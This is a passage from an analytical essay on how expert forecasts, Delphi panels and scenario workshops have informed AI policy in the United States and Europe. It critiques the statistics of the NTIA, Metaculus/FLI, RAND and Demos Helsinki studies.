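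The last condition can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each new model raises the chance by one percentage point over its predecessor, ten releases raise it by ten points, although no single release looks alarming. NTIA partly anticipated this by adding that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to release another. The Bellagio signatories had left the choice of baseline open, and this example suggests why that choice matters.

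NTIA accepted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model. It therefore proposed monitoring closed models, which usually gain new capabilities first. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time before open models catch up. Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated the runway at about a year and a half and the company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year, while Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. If the runway is six months and an agency takes a year to write a rule, open models will have the dangerous capability before the rule is ready.

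An appendix shows how monitoring could lead to action. Experts would judge how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If it took a doctorate and a heavily regulated supplier, the suggested response is to do nothing. NTIA presents the grid as an illustration. Specialists would have to make specific judgements to fill it in, which is a different task from drafting a text that 18 people can sign.

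NTIA also acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of the risks. It noted that the executive order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights), yet a newer Llama model with 8 billion already beat an older one with 70 billion on several tests. NTIA (2024) was less guarded in a public fact sheet issued the same day, where it described its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available. In the report itself, it had declined to say whether open models did more good than harm overall.

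### Did the meetings influence the report?

None of the report's 286 endnotes cites any of the three meetings. The Bellagio meeting is probably missing because its joint paper came out on 23 July 2024, a week before the report. The paper's signatories knew of the consultation and praised the comments it had drawn, but attributed the consultation to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency.

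The participants are easier to find in NTIA's citations. NTIA cites earlier papers by Irene Solaiman, Elizabeth Seger and Peter Henderson, who all signed the Bellagio text. It cites comments from Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, whose staff spoke at the Princeton–Stanford workshop, and from RAND. It also cites Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief published three months after the workshop.

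About 15 of the federal report's endnotes cite a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models on society. The paper sets out a framework for assessing marginal risk, and its co-authors include Pineau, Ho, Henderson and Klyman. Some of the same people thus developed a question that Ho had raised on a panel in September 2023, and it became the basis of the federal report ten months after the panel.

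The workshop may have helped by bringing the co-authors together, but several of them already worked on the subject and might have written the paper anyway. Many other organisations, including Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, also urged NTIA to use marginal risk. The clearest way to get an idea into the report was to write a comment or research paper that officials could quote, and discussions visibly affected the report only when a participant did so.

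### A change of policy in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to publish them. NTIA had rejected a similar policy of promoting openness, arguing that it would make new risks harder for the government to understand. Some of the monitoring survived, because the plan also called for a Commerce Department centre, the former AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

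The plan's case for openness relied more on international competition than on marginal risk. It argued that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, so the United States should have the leading ones. NTIA had listed wider use of American open models as a geopolitical benefit of openness, but only as one consideration among many.

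## A 2023 workshop that put probabilities on the effects of AI policies

In the spring of 2023, the online forecasting platform Metaculus ran a two-day workshop to try to put numbers on how much a given rule would change what happens. Participants in the later American meetings on open models never had to do this. Metaculus ran the workshop with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy organisation that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. They called the project AI Pathways and designed it to support US policymakers.

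Filan (2025), an interview with Anthony Aguirre, introduces him as the man behind both organisations. They both aimed to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning the danger that AI systems with the wrong goals destroy humanity or its prospects. None of the published forecasts covers the cost of a policy.

### From four futures to forecasting questions

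*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes how the organisers began with four scenarios for 2030, a technique that governments also use. The scenarios differ in how fast AI advances, whether one system or many lead, and whether laboratories and countries cooperate.

- **The Pause Perdures:** society chooses to hold AI at about the level of GPT-5 and enforces the limit.
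- **Gatekeeper:** a multinational non-governmental organisation controls a single superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals.
- **Accelerando, Diminuendo:** competing companies build AI that at first benefits most people, but humans gradually lose track of what it is doing and the population begins to fall.
- **Crash on Takeoff:** a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

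The scenarios were used to generate questions, not to make predictions. The human population collapses or starts to fall in two of the four, but the panel gave only a 2 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030.

Subject experts then named developments that could push the world towards each scenario. The group ranked these indicators, took the top twenty or so and looked for US policies or agreements between laboratories that might affect them. Small teams made forecasts on the resulting questions. Each team included technical experts, policy experts and at least one Pro Forecaster, someone Metaculus selects for a strong forecasting record.

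About 20 people took part, but each question received only five or six forecasts on average. Aldred reports the medians and warns that they have "low to moderate resilience", so new information or a different panel could easily change them.

### What the panel forecast

Participants were most optimistic about two rules for software. One would prevent language models from calling their own APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. That spring, programmers had released tools such as Auto-GPT, which call a language model repeatedly so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. Participants considered whether such an agent might rewrite the software around the model, become more capable and then do it again, which the API restriction would try to stop. The other rule was an export control that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model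 above a stated level of power.

The panel also made several pairs of conditional forecasts.

| Outcome | Condition | If it holds | If not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents repeatedly improve their own software | API restrictions | 67% | 90% | −23 points |
| AI agents repeatedly improve their own software | Both API restrictions and model export controls | 60% | 90% | −30 points |
| More than ten actors at the forefront of AI in 2030 | Compute restrictions | 68% | 51% | +17 points |
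| US compute restrictions by 2025 | A "moderate AI catastrophe" happens first | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

Aldred concludes that both software rules are potentially high-impact. The evidence for export controls is weaker than it looks, because the panel never forecast their effect alone. It gave API restrictions a 7 per cent chance of adoption by 2027, and API restrictions combined with export controls a 5 per cent chance. These figures imply a five-in-seven chance that export controls would also be in place if API restrictions were adopted, so the 67 per cent does not isolate the effect of API restrictions either.

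The panel expected little action from the US government. It gave a 15 per cent chance to limits on computing capacity by 2027, 15 per cent to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026, and 7 per cent to compulsory firmware that tracks how chips are used by 2028. It gave a 16 per cent chance to a treaty in which the United States and China open their large training runs to each other by 2030. Aldred summarises the outlook as a "low likelihood of meaningful U.S. policy action on AI before 2027", where "meaningful" means action that non-trivially reduces existential risk. The report gives no probability for that overall claim.

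The panel estimated a 50 per cent chance that three of the largest AI laboratories would issue "a joint statement committing to constrain capabilities development or deployment before 2027".

The most alarming figure, an 80 per cent chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030, depends heavily on how that term is defined. A disaster only has to prompt a public statement of concern from a head of state, cabinet member or similar official in one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A serious hack that led a British minister to express concern might well count.

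### How much weight can 17 points bear?

Compute restrictions would limit how much computing power a developer may have or use. Participants expected them to leave slightly more laboratories near the front, partly because the leaders could no longer race ahead. The expected effect is the difference between the two conditional forecasts:

Effect = P(outcome | policy) − P(outcome | no policy) = 68% − 51% = +17 percentage points

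With so few forecasts, one person's answer can account for most of that gap. The report does not include the individual answers, but these five invented forecasters would give the same two medians.

| Forecaster | With restrictions | Without restrictions | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 30% | +5 |
| B | 70% | 45% | +25 |
| C | 55% | 51% | +4 |
| D | 68% | 66% | +2 |
| E | 85% | 80% | +5 |
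| **Median** | **68%** | **51%** | **+5** |

Only B expects a large effect. The difference between the medians is 17 points, but the median of the individual differences is 5. If B had missed the session, the medians would have been 61.5 and 58.5 per cent, and the published effect would have been 3 points.

A rough calculation supports the same caution. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 points, the median of five would vary by about 11 points from one panel to the next, and the gap between the medians of two separate panels would vary by about 15. Asking the same people both questions reduces this noise, because someone who expects a crowded field will give high answers to both.

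Participants were also asked how many actors would be at the forefront of transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution). Their median answer was four and the upper quartile was seven, which adds to the doubt because it is hard to reconcile with a chance of at least 51 per cent that there will be more than ten in 2030. The two questions may refer to different dates, since transformative AI might not arrive in 2030, or different small groups may have answered them.

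Larger forecasting efforts have not settled how many frontier labs there will be. The public Metaculus question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) opened the day after the report appeared, and 67 forecasters estimated six. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest run. One company can train several of these models, so this is not a forecast of the number of labs.

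### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

Futures in which a government adopts compute restrictions may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the 17 points would not be an estimate of what the restrictions do, even with many more careful forecasters.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 56 of them chips are cheap and many firms can train leading models, so there is an 80 per cent chance of more than ten actors at the forefront. In the other 44 chips are expensive and the chance is 20 per cent. Assume that compute restrictions have no effect at all on the number of actors. But a crowded field alarms Congress, which adopts restrictions in 12 of the 56 cheap-chip futures and only 3 of the 44 expensive ones. A perfectly informed forecaster would then answer:

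With restrictions: (12 × 80% + 3 × 20%) ÷ 15 = 68%

Without restrictions: (44 × 80% + 41 × 20%) ÷ 85 = 51%

These figures match the workshop's, even though the policy in this example has no effect. To find the causal effect, the forecaster has to compare futures that are alike except for the policy. Statisticians write this as P(outcome | do(policy)) − P(outcome | do(no policy)), where "do" means that someone imposes the policy regardless of the circumstances. Here the difference is 80 − 80 in the cheap-chip futures and 20 − 20 in the others, so the effect is zero in both.

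*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on a proposal to let prediction markets choose policies, makes the same point with vitamin D. People with high levels of it die less often, but they are also richer and thinner and smoke less, so the difference in deaths is weak evidence of the vitamin's effect. Medical researchers can run a randomised trial to measure that effect, but a national government can hardly run one on a compute limit. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem persists even when everyone in the market is fully rational, so better forecasters would not remove it.

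The workshop's panel thought a moderate catastrophe would raise the chance of compute restrictions from 10 to 30 per cent. If such a catastrophe had a 25 per cent chance of happening, it would have happened in half of the futures with restrictions and only about a fifth of those without. Someone comparing the two groups would therefore partly be measuring the effects of the catastrophe.

The same doubt applies to the 23 points for API restrictions, and the direction of the error is unclear. The forecast would understate the benefit if governments imposed such restrictions mostly in worlds where agents were already improving themselves, and overstate it if they did so mostly where laboratories were already cautious.

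A convener could reduce the error by asking forecasters to assume that Congress votes on a specified bill in 2025, that no major accident has happened before the vote, and that one senator's absence decides the result. The futures with and without the law would then be much more alike. The convener could also ask each forecaster directly for the law's causal effect, with reasons, so that readers could see whether the answer depended on the law or on the events that led to it.

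### The forecasts and what happened

By early December 2026, events had largely settled five of the workshop's forecasts, and a sixth depends on how one reads the question.

| Event | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, from 2023, but revoked in January 2025 |
| Compute capacity restrictions by 2027 | 15% | No |
| API restrictions by 2027 | 7% | No |
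| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| Joint statement by three of the largest laboratories before 2027 | 50% | Disputable |

The panel's clearest miss was a reporting requirement it had thought unlikely. Within six months of the workshop, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Capable open models also arrived earlier than the panel expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model well ahead of the original GPT-4, under a permissive licence.

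The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On the first five rows the panel scores 0.24, only slightly better than the second. But if the reporting rule doesn't count because it was no longer in force by 2026, the score improves to 0.10. Five forecasts are too few to judge the panel, since one disputed outcome can change the score this much.

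Whether the joint statement happened is disputable. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below thresholds. That arguably fits the workshop's wording, but Metaculus resolved a similar public question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, as "No". Pressure for a firmer agreement grew later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the "need" to slow down, but that no laboratory could risk doing so alone.

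The US government later issued export controls on models, but in forms the panel had not asked about. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whereas the panel had imagined a ban on open-sourcing powerful ones (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls*, 2025). In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling them for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions 18 days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

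The panel was therefore too pessimistic about whether the US government would act at all, though none of these three measures lasted. It is impossible to score whether any of them was "meaningful" in the workshop's sense, because nobody can observe a small reduction in existential risk.

No one can score the estimated effects of the policies either, because at most one of the two futures in each pair will happen. In Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, for example, 12 forecasters expected AI capable of developing AI software in July 2028 if the United States restricted compute and in April 2027 if it did not. The country imposed no restrictions, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast, and no one can test the 15-month delay that the forecasters attributed to the policy.

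### After the workshop

Metaculus planned more AI Pathways workshops, beginning in June 2023, but no report of a second one seems to have appeared. It did continue with public forecasts, including *Regulation of AI* (2023), a series of 70 questions that focuses on what the United States could do about AI risk in the near term.

It is not known whether any official used the workshop's results. Aldred's report names no agency that requested the forecasts or agreed to receive them. INFER, a forecasting programme that now belongs to RAND, worked more closely with its users that year. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Looking back*, INFER held workshops on Iran and other subjects with experts from inside and outside US intelligence and defence, and gave analysts reports to help them monitor warning signals.

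In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger recommends starting from questions that policymakers have. AI Pathways started instead from four imagined futures. An official drafting the reporting rule in the summer of 2023 would have learned from it that the rule had a 15 per cent chance of adoption, but nothing about how large a training run should be before developers have to report it.

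## Two Delphi studies that rated policy options in the United States and Europe

The AI Pathways panel only estimated what a rule would change, but two later panels rated policy options directly. In spring 2024, Ojanen and colleagues, researchers at the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, surveyed European experts on the future of the EU's AI rules. In January and February 2025, RAND surveyed American experts on ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Both teams used a version of the Delphi method and asked separately how desirable and how realistic each option was.

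### RAND's panel on preventing catastrophe

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) looked for the measures most likely to encourage behaviour that reduces the risk of catastrophe from dangers such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI systems. They asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy about 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three online rounds.

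A digest of the report, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), puts the panel at 16. Perhaps 24 people started and 16 finished. If so, a third of the panel dropped out, and each person's answer in the last round made up about 6 per cent of the total instead of 4.

Participants considered most categories uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, so "promising" in this study means better than the alternatives. The table shows the two categories that did best and three that did worst, with examples of what each could involve.

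| Category | What it could involve | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Payments to outsiders who report flaws, legal protection for researchers | Most promising |
| Voluntary safety standards | Developers agree to test and secure their models in a common way | Most promising |
| Mandatory safety standards | A law sets the tests that a model has to pass | Least promising |
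| Mandatory audits | A law requires an outside body to examine each developer | Least promising |
| Government restrictions on actors | A law limits who may build or use certain models | Least promising |

The two favoured categories can begin without action by Congress, which was probably their main advantage, because participants thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. A company can open a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws, as soon as it has the budget. It can also offer researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban them for testing a model in good faith, and a state legislature could turn that promise into law. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Software companies have used all three practices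 for years.

A mandatory audit can fail at more steps. Congress has to pass a statute, an agency has to write the rules, someone has to train the auditors, and the law has to survive a challenge in court. If each step independently has a 70 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all four do is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

Voluntary standards may also serve as a basis for binding ones, as ThinkTankWeekly suggests. For example, if five developers have tested their models for biological risks in the same way for two years, a legislature can adopt that test knowing it is workable. So an expert who prefers a voluntary standard today does not necessarily oppose a mandatory one in 2030.

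Romanosky and colleagues accept that even the most promising measures have limitations. A bounty pays for the discovery of a flaw, but the developer may still release the model without fixing it. The least careful developers are also the most likely to ignore a voluntary standard.

Malicious users are harder still to influence. ThinkTankWeekly gives average effectiveness ratings of 3.3 for AI developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. If the scale ran from 1 to 5, as such scales usually do, the last figure is well below the midpoint. This matters because malicious users would carry out many cyberattacks and almost any attack with a biological weapon. Measures for developers can still help, since a developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with attacks, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that training.

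The ranking also combines how much good a policy would do with how likely it is to be adopted, which Murray Turoff, who designed the Policy Delphi, wanted to keep separate. Mandatory audits may have ranked near the bottom because participants thought they would do little good, because they thought Congress would never require them, or both. The reason matters to a legislator in California, since reluctance in Congress need not stop a state law. By contrast, the 76 experts who answered the survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) put third-party audits among their top three measures.

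### Why RAND's experts grew more sceptical

By the end of the study, participants had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories. There are at least three possible reasons, each with different implications for a government.

The shift may be what a Delphi study is supposed to produce. If a lawyer explains in round one that no federal agency has the authority to order an audit, an engineer who did not know this has good reason to give a lower rating in round two, and the final ratings are then better than the early ones.

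Experts may also have changed their minds because President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order while the study was under way. An expert could reasonably have thought a reporting rule feasible in early January and unlikely in February. The later rating would then be more current, but it would also depend heavily on one administration's first weeks.

Finally, the average can fall without anyone changing their mind. Imagine that 12 of the 24 experts rate the feasibility of a measure at 4 out of 5 and the other 12 rate it at 2, which gives an average of 3. Eight of the optimists then leave the study, perhaps because they are busy drafting bills. The remaining 16 repeat their earlier answers:

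(4 × 4 + 12 × 2) ÷ 16 = 2.5

The published result would show a panel that had grown more pessimistic, even though nobody had changed their ratings. A convener can rule this out by comparing ratings only from people who answered in both rounds. Asking people why they changed a rating would help distinguish between the other two explanations.

### Demos Helsinki's panel on European rules

Ojanen and colleagues first took the subjects they had identified from background research to an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023. The experts approved of the general scope and direction, and the team built the first questionnaire on that basis.

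The roundtable did not catch every problem. Several respondents later found it hard to rank long lists of issues because many seemed equally important to them. A question on the EU's priorities also lost most of its value, because it asked people to rate each of five priorities from 1 to 5 and some ranked them instead, using each number only once. A group discussion can show that researchers have chosen the right subjects, but misreadings like this tend to appear only when people fill in the form alone.

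In April 2024 the team invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Twenty-two answered the first questionnaire and 19 answered the second, which closed on 18 June, five days after the date of the final AI Act. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members: ten from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine academics, seven policymakers and three people from industry. Only about one in nine of those invited answered the first questionnaire, and they may well have held stronger views than those who did not.

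The study departed from normal Delphi practice in two ways. Ojanen and colleagues used round two to ask new questions about specific policies, and referred only to general findings from round one rather than sending back detailed results for the panel to reconsider. They also let seven new people join in round two, whereas organisers usually restrict later rounds to those who answered the first.

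The first round had produced a large amount of data, and a Policy Delphi is not meant to produce agreement. New members widened the range of views but could not revise answers they had never given.

The study lost the main advantage of having several rounds. Nobody answered the same question twice, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind after reading another person's argument. It is closer to two related surveys with generous space for comments. However, dropout could not be mistaken for a change of opinion, whereas in RAND's study it could have been. The team saw no systematic difference between the answers of new and returning members, although groups of seven and 12 could have revealed only a large difference.

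### What the European panel concluded

The panel's firmest prediction came in response to a questionnaire statement that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. Eighteen of 22 respondents thought this likely or very likely, and 18 of the 21 who rated its desirability thought it undesirable. One respondent pointed out that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still considered it rushed. Another rejected the premise that regulation must keep pace with technology, writing that regulation "sets out societal values and expectations that new technologies need to align to".

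Eighteen of 21 respondents wanted robust international treaties or governing bodies for AI by the end of the decade, but only six of 22 thought they were likely. In round two, the panel rated the importance of several forums for global cooperation from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). Technical standards bodies had the highest average, 3.6, just ahead of international agreements, and the United Nations system had the lowest, 2.8.

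The questionnaire also listed six ways to keep the EU's rules up to date as AI changes.

| Way to keep the rules up to date | Average importance (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Sufficient resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 4.44 |
| Updates through implementing and delegated acts | 3.94 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI | 3.61 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach | 3.61 |
| Standard-setting with industry | 3.56 |
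| Regulatory sandboxes | 3.39 |

Delegated acts let the Commission amend details of a law without passing a new one. A technology-neutral definition avoids naming techniques that may go out of date. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can test products before they have to comply fully. EU lawmakers have relied heavily on neutral definitions and sandboxes to make the rules last, but the panel thought money and staff for enforcement mattered more than either. Some respondents cited the EU's data protection law, which was strict on paper but, in their view, weakly enforced.

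This is a useful warning to a government that is refining definitions while its regulator is short of staff. But the question made the top-rated option easy to support, because few experts would call *sufficient* resources unimportant and nobody had to say which other budget should fund them. The panel also did not dismiss sandboxes, since all six options scored above the midpoint.

The same experts were unsure whether they would get the enforcement they wanted. On average, they rated the probability that the AI Office would become a powerful agency within five years at 3.2 out of 5, barely above neutral. Ojanen and colleagues worry that the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's 2025 package of proposals to simplify EU digital law, could take away some of the tools the authorities need.

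Four-fifths of the panel disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation. One respondent argued that the approach had already failed in Britain, where developers had promised early access for testing and then not provided it. However, the question described self-regulation as working "through standardization, conformity assessments and code of practices", so an expert who liked industry standards but wanted the state to enforce them had no obvious answer. The panel's average rating for standard-setting with industry suggests that many panel members were in that position.

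The team acknowledges that the panel's composition matters more on self-regulation than on any other question. Only one panel member from industry answered round two. If five more company employees had taken part and all had favoured self-regulation, the share against it would have fallen from about 80 per cent to a little over 60.

RAND's panel ranked voluntary standards near the top, but the European panel rejected reliance on self-regulation. The panels differed partly because the Europeans were judging what should happen under a binding law the EU had just adopted, while the Americans were comparing measures in a country where no such law was expected.

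### How one person can change a consensus

Ojanen and colleagues measured the panel's agreement on each question by taking the two neighbouring answers with the largest combined share of responses. A share of at least 80 per cent counted as high consensus, at least 70 per cent as medium and at least 60 per cent as low. Anything lower counted as no consensus.

On regulatory lag, 45 per cent of respondents chose "likely" and 36 per cent chose "very likely":

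45% + 36% = 81%, which is high consensus

With 22 respondents, those shares represent ten people and eight people, or 81.8 per cent combined. If one of these 18 had chosen "neutral" instead, the figure would have been 77.3 per cent, which is only medium consensus. A single changed answer would also lower the consensus level for some of the study's other main findings but not others.

| Finding | Share of the panel | With one person fewer |
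|---|---|---|
| Regulatory lag is likely | 18 of 22 (82%), high | 17 of 22 (77%), medium |
| Regulatory lag is undesirable | 18 of 21 (86%), high | 17 of 21 (81%), high |
| Global governance is desirable | 18 of 21 (86%), high | 17 of 21 (81%), high |
| Enforcement resources are important | 15 of 18 (83%), high | 14 of 18 (78%), medium |
| The EU should not rely on self-regulation | 16 of 20 (80%), high | 15 of 20 (75%), medium |

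In the last row, the percentages in the main results fit 20 answers, but the average and standard deviation in the appendix fit 19. If 19 people answered, the 15 who disagreed with self-regulation make up 79 per cent, which is medium consensus. The main results probably include a partly completed questionnaire that the team otherwise left out. The panel reached "high consensus" against self-regulation only if that questionnaire is counted.

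This doesn't make the underlying findings wrong, because most of the panel expects regulation to lag whether the count is 17 or 18 out of 22. But whoever writes a minister's briefing is likely to repeat the label and leave out the count, and a reader could then mistake the gap between "medium" and "high" for a real difference of opinion.

A more serious problem is that the rule can pair "neutral" with a view on either side. The panel rated the chance that governments would severely restrict the development of larger AI models in the next few years because of safety concerns. Nine of 22 chose "unlikely" and nine chose "neutral", a combined 82 per cent that counts as high consensus, although only ten people, fewer than half, thought such restrictions unlikely or very unlikely. In round two, 11 of 19 (58 per cent) agreed that the EU should proactively regulate the computing power and chips behind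 AI, but the rule counts this majority as no consensus.

Ojanen and colleagues report that the panel showed more consensus, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected. Someone who ticks "neutral" may think the chances are about even, may have no idea, or may find the question badly worded. Turoff's scales avoided this ambiguity by leaving out a neutral option. Ojanen's team did publish the counts for all five answers, which are more informative for a government than a summary label such as "consensus".

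### The gap between what experts want and what they expect

Ojanen and colleagues call their central result a "desirability-probability gap". Respondents rated eight statements about the future by how desirable and how probable each outcome was. The averages are on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

| Outcome | Desirability | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by 2030 | 4.38 | 2.91 | +1.47 |
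| New ways for EU citizens to take part in AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 | +1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure at the core of EU policy | 3.95 | 3.09 | +0.86 |
| A powerful AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | +0.68 |
| Severe restrictions on larger models | 3.33 | 2.68 | +0.65 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach stays appropriate | 3.70 | 3.10 | +0.60 |
| EU regulation drives innovation elsewhere | 1.86 | 2.64 | −0.78 |
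| AI develops too fast for governments | 1.67 | 4.18 | −2.51 |

In all eight rows, the panel expected worse outcomes than it wanted. It rated the six outcomes it liked as less probable than desirable and the two it disliked as more probable than desirable. The difference is largest for regulatory lag, which is not a policy but may explain much of the difference in the other rows, because ambitious policies are less likely to arrive in time if governments fall behind.

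The differences between the desirability and probability ratings are rough, because a step on one scale may not equal a step on the other. The average probability ratings for global governance and citizen participation are also only slightly below neutral. Ojanen and colleagues say the panel saw these outcomes as the most improbable, but it rated severe restrictions on larger models as even less probable. It would be more accurate to say that the panel strongly wanted global governance and citizen participation and was unsure whether either would happen.

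Desirability ratings can be generous because respondents don't have to choose between options. The team also asked respondents to rank five aims for AI governance, and citizen participation came last, behind aims such as transparency and the safety of advanced models. The average ranks ranged only from 2.8 to 3.1, so the order is uncertain. Still, a government that saw only citizen participation's desirability rating of 4.14 might overestimate its priority for these experts.

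The evidence of a gap between desirability and feasibility is less clear for the RAND study. ThinkTankWeekly reports that the experts rated nearly all the categories as desirable but doubted their feasibility. Romanosky and colleagues write that most categories were uncertain on both counts, and their summary carries more weight because the study is their own. Both descriptions could fit the same numbers. If a measure averages 3.4 out of 5 for desirability, one writer may call it desirable because it is above the midpoint, and another uncertain because it is close to the midpoint. Feasibility clearly became a bigger concern as the study went on.

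The two teams also measured slightly different things, as RAND asked whether a measure was feasible and Demos Helsinki asked whether an outcome was probable. Citizen panels on AI would be quite feasible for the EU, which has held such panels on other subjects, but they are improbable if nobody in the Commission is pushing for them. In a year of crisis, a staff of auditors large enough to examine every model each week might seem probable but be infeasible, because politicians promise it and cannot deliver it.

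Ojanen and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Some are old, and they quote Jean-Claude Juncker, a former president of the European Commission, who said that politicians know what to do but not how to win re-election afterwards. Others are more specific to AI. A few companies control much of the technology, so elections change less than they would in most policy areas. Talk of an international race also makes options that might slow a country down look unrealistic. A 2023 Delphi study of AI ethics by Bernd Stahl and colleagues found similar pessimism, but its panel gave formal regulation and citizens' juries some of its lowest support, so panels that are similarly pessimistic can still disagree about which policies they want.

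### When a low feasibility rating helps to sink a measure

Experts who rate a policy's political feasibility are predicting what politicians will do, and politicians may read their ratings. A low rating can therefore be self-fulfilling, as when a minister drops a bill because a panel thought it would never pass.

Suppose a minister can spend the year on either mandatory audits or voluntary standards. Audits would cut the chance of a major accident by three percentage points if they came into force, and voluntary standards would cut it by one. A panel gives audits a 20 per cent chance of coming into force and voluntary standards an 80 per cent chance. The expected benefits are:

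Audits: 3 × 20% = 0.6 points

Voluntary standards: 1 × 80% = 0.8 points

The minister chooses voluntary standards. But the panel's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of success for audits applied when ministers showed little interest in them. If this minister's support would raise the chance to 50 per cent, the expected benefit of audits would be 1.5 points, nearly twice that of voluntary standards. The minister needed an estimate of the chance of success with government support, which the panel had not made.

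In their RAND report, Romanosky and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may do well to focus on the more promising measures that do not need the federal government. This is practical advice for a company or a state official. But a member of Congress who follows it makes the panel's low expectations of Congress slightly more likely to come true.

A good argument on the other side is that a government has limited time, and a doomed bill can use up a year in which a modest measure would have passed. The panel has also been right about the US government so far. By December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on catastrophic AI risks, although members had proposed several. The panel's period of five to ten years still had at least three years left.

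Feasibility ratings also go out of date faster than most expert judgements. RAND published its report on 25 March 2026, more than a year after the panel had finished. In between, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which places binding duties on developers of frontier models. The law's passage fits what Romanosky and colleagues suggested, that progress may depend on the states. It also shows that a mandatory rule was feasible in the United States without going through Congress. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

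Likewise, an official would have been wrong to stop drafting the compulsory reporting rule because of the AI Pathways panel's low forecast for it.

A convener can reduce the danger by asking experts why they think a policy is unfeasible, since a panel might rate audits 2 out of 5 for very different reasons. If the experts think there are too few auditors, political support won't fix the shortage soon, and the government should start by training some. If they think a handful of senators would object, the government can negotiate with those senators.

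## Scenario workshops and crisis exercises inside governments

Each expert on a Delphi panel judges a policy against the future they expect. Two experts may disagree about an audit law only because one imagines three American companies leading AI in 2030 and the other imagines thirty companies in ten countries. A scenario workshop removes this source of disagreement by giving everyone the same description of the future, and usually several in turn. In a crisis exercise, participants must also decide what to do as events get worse. Since 2023, officials in Europe and North America have tried both methods on AI.

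### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government on scientific evidence, developed its first AI scenarios in 2023. The scenarios describe the world in 2030, and officials can use them to test a policy before adopting it. The office consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government.

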